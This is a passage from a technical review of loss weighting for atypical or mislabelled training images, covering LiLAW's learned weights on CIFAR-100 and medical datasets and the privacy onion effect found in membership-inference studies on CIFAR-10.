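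Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of the weights to the exponential tail of cross-entropy, not to the size of the network. They propose a loss that falls more slowly at large margins $m$, in proportion to $1/m^{\alpha}$ for some positive $\alpha$. Multiplying this loss by 0.01 is no longer equivalent to shifting the margin by a fixed amount. For two examples at right angles, with $\alpha=1$, the ratio of the margins approaches $0.01^{1/3}$, or about 0.22, instead of 1.

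In tests on an unbalanced two-class version of CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, with more weight given to under-represented images, their loss consistently beat weighted cross-entropy, by up to 9% in test accuracy. This is good evidence that weights can matter in a network that fits every training example. However, in their linear theory, a low weight permanently reduces an atypical image's margin but does not stop the final classifier from getting that image right.

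Wang and colleagues note that, with cross-entropy, adding a constant to the class scores acts much like weighting examples and needs regularisation or early stopping to have a lasting effect. The same should apply to the fixed logit shift in memorisation-aware training.

### Learned weights

Some methods learn the weights from data. *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) describes earlier examples such as Meta-Weight-Net, in which a small extra network produces the weights and learns from a separate set of correctly labelled images. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) replaces the extra network with three numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$, and allows wrong labels in the separate set too.

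Let $s$ be the probability the network gives to the recorded label and $M$ its highest probability for any class. LiLAW multiplies the image's loss by

$$\sigma(\alpha s-M)+\sigma(M-\beta s)+e^{-(\delta s-M)^2/2},$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The three terms mainly respond to easy, hard and moderate images. After each training batch, the method takes one gradient step on the three numbers to lower the weighted loss on a validation batch. They start at 10, 2 and 6.

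The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-100, with randomly assigned wrong labels.

| Wrong labels | Accuracy without LiLAW | Change with LiLAW |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.85% | −0.01 |
| 10% | 79.59% | +0.20 |
| 50% | 75.20% | +1.35 |
| 80% | 66.64% | +3.20 |

LiLAW made no difference when the labels were clean, and its benefit mostly grew with the share of wrong labels. With 50% wrong labels, it raised average accuracy across five random starts from 74.71% to 76.21%, a gain well outside the variation between runs.

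The network in these experiments could not fit everything, because Moturu and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last two layers, for 10 epochs with early stopping. Training all the layers without LiLAW gave only 46.32% accuracy at 50% wrong labels, so limiting what the network could change affected accuracy far more than weighting the examples did. This limit may also explain why training on only the correctly labelled half gave 74.34%, slightly less than training on everything. The restricted network probably memorised few of the wrong labels, so removing them did little to offset the loss of half the images.

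Moturu and colleagues ran a better test on ten medical image datasets, training every layer of a pretrained ResNet-18. With clean labels, LiLAW raised accuracy on nine of the ten, with a median change of about 0.6 points. With 50% wrong labels, it raised accuracy on all ten by 0.4 to 20.4 points, with a median of about 2.4. On Clothing-1M, a large set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, it raised accuracy from 69.21% to 71.44%. Two methods that need more computation did better, and the best reached 72.16%.

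It is less clear that LiLAW works by down-weighting doubtful images. With the starting values, an image gets a weight of 1.28 if the network gives its recorded label a probability of 0.95. The weight is 1.90 if the recorded label gets 0.05 and another class gets 0.95. A confidently misclassified image therefore gets more weight than an easy one, whereas Benign Adversarial Training would give it less.

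However, LiLAW's weight depends on the network's probabilities, and the published algorithm lets the gradient pass through the weight. Raising the recorded label's probability from 0.05 also raises the weight, which partly offsets the fall in the loss. With two classes, the misclassified image's gradient is 1.05 times what it would be without weighting, compared with 1.29 times for the easy image. The method therefore slightly reduces the misclassified image's influence relative to the easy one's, at least at the start.

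Moturu and colleagues show that the validation gradient always lowers $\alpha$ and raises $\beta$, so the data mainly affect how fast they change. Comparing the learned weights with a fixed schedule of the same shape would show how much of the gain depends on learning them.

LiLAW's weights are always positive, and its formula would give every image the same weight if the network assigned every recorded label a probability near 1. Xu, Ye and Ruan likewise conclude that the effect of weights learned together with a classifier eventually disappears. LiLAW's benefit therefore probably depends on stopping training early. Correcting labels avoids this limit because a new label changes the solution that training approaches. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) combines label correction with example weights.

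### Removal and the onion effect

Removing an image does change the final solution, but it also changes which of the remaining images are atypical. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* while studying membership inference, an attack in which someone tries to tell whether a particular image was in a network's training set. The images most vulnerable to this attack are generally outliers, and some are mislabelled.

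Carlini and colleagues measured how exposed each CIFAR-10 training image was to an attack that guesses whether an image was used in training. They used 200,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the set, then removed the 5,000 most exposed images and repeated the measurements. They set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images that were not in training. On the full set, it identified 1.5% of the training images. If the other 45,000 images had stayed as safe as before, the rate would have fallen to 0.1% after the removal, but it fell only to 0.6% because many images that had been safe were now exposed.

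Removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as successful as before, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Spare capacity was not the cause either, because the remaining CIFAR-10 images were still exposed when the researchers filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100.

The effect is local. For ten images that became much more exposed, removing only the 25 training images that most affected each one produced more than half of the increase in exposure. Carlini and colleagues compare this to removing a linear classifier's support vectors, which moves the boundary and leaves other examples nearest to it.

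A fixed memorisation score can become out of date once images are removed. In an invented example, a training set has two images of ostriches, one in an odder pose than the other. Networks trained without the odder one classify it correctly 30% of the time, and networks trained without the other classify that one correctly 60% of the time. If networks always fit the images they train on, the scores are 0.7 and 0.4, so a cut-off of 0.5 removes only the odder ostrich. Without that similar image in the training set, the remaining ostrich's score might rise to 0.9, which is above the cut-off.

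Recomputing the scores after each removal doesn't solve this. Carlini and colleagues removed 100 images at a time in 50 rounds, measuring exposure again before each round. The attack succeeded almost exactly as often as after a single removal of 5,000, and more than 80% of the images removed in the single step were also removed in the 50 rounds. The ranking was therefore not badly out of date, and the problem remains because removing some outliers exposes other images.

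Exposure to this attack is different from harm to accuracy, and Carlini and colleagues did not measure accuracy on typical images. Overall accuracy fell by at most two points after they removed the most exposed tenth of the data, so the removal did not help a network in ordinary training. The onion effect is a smaller problem when removing wrong labels, because a dataset contains a limited number of them and removal can stop when they are gone. Removal by memorisation score has no such stopping point, since some of the remaining images will always be the least typical.
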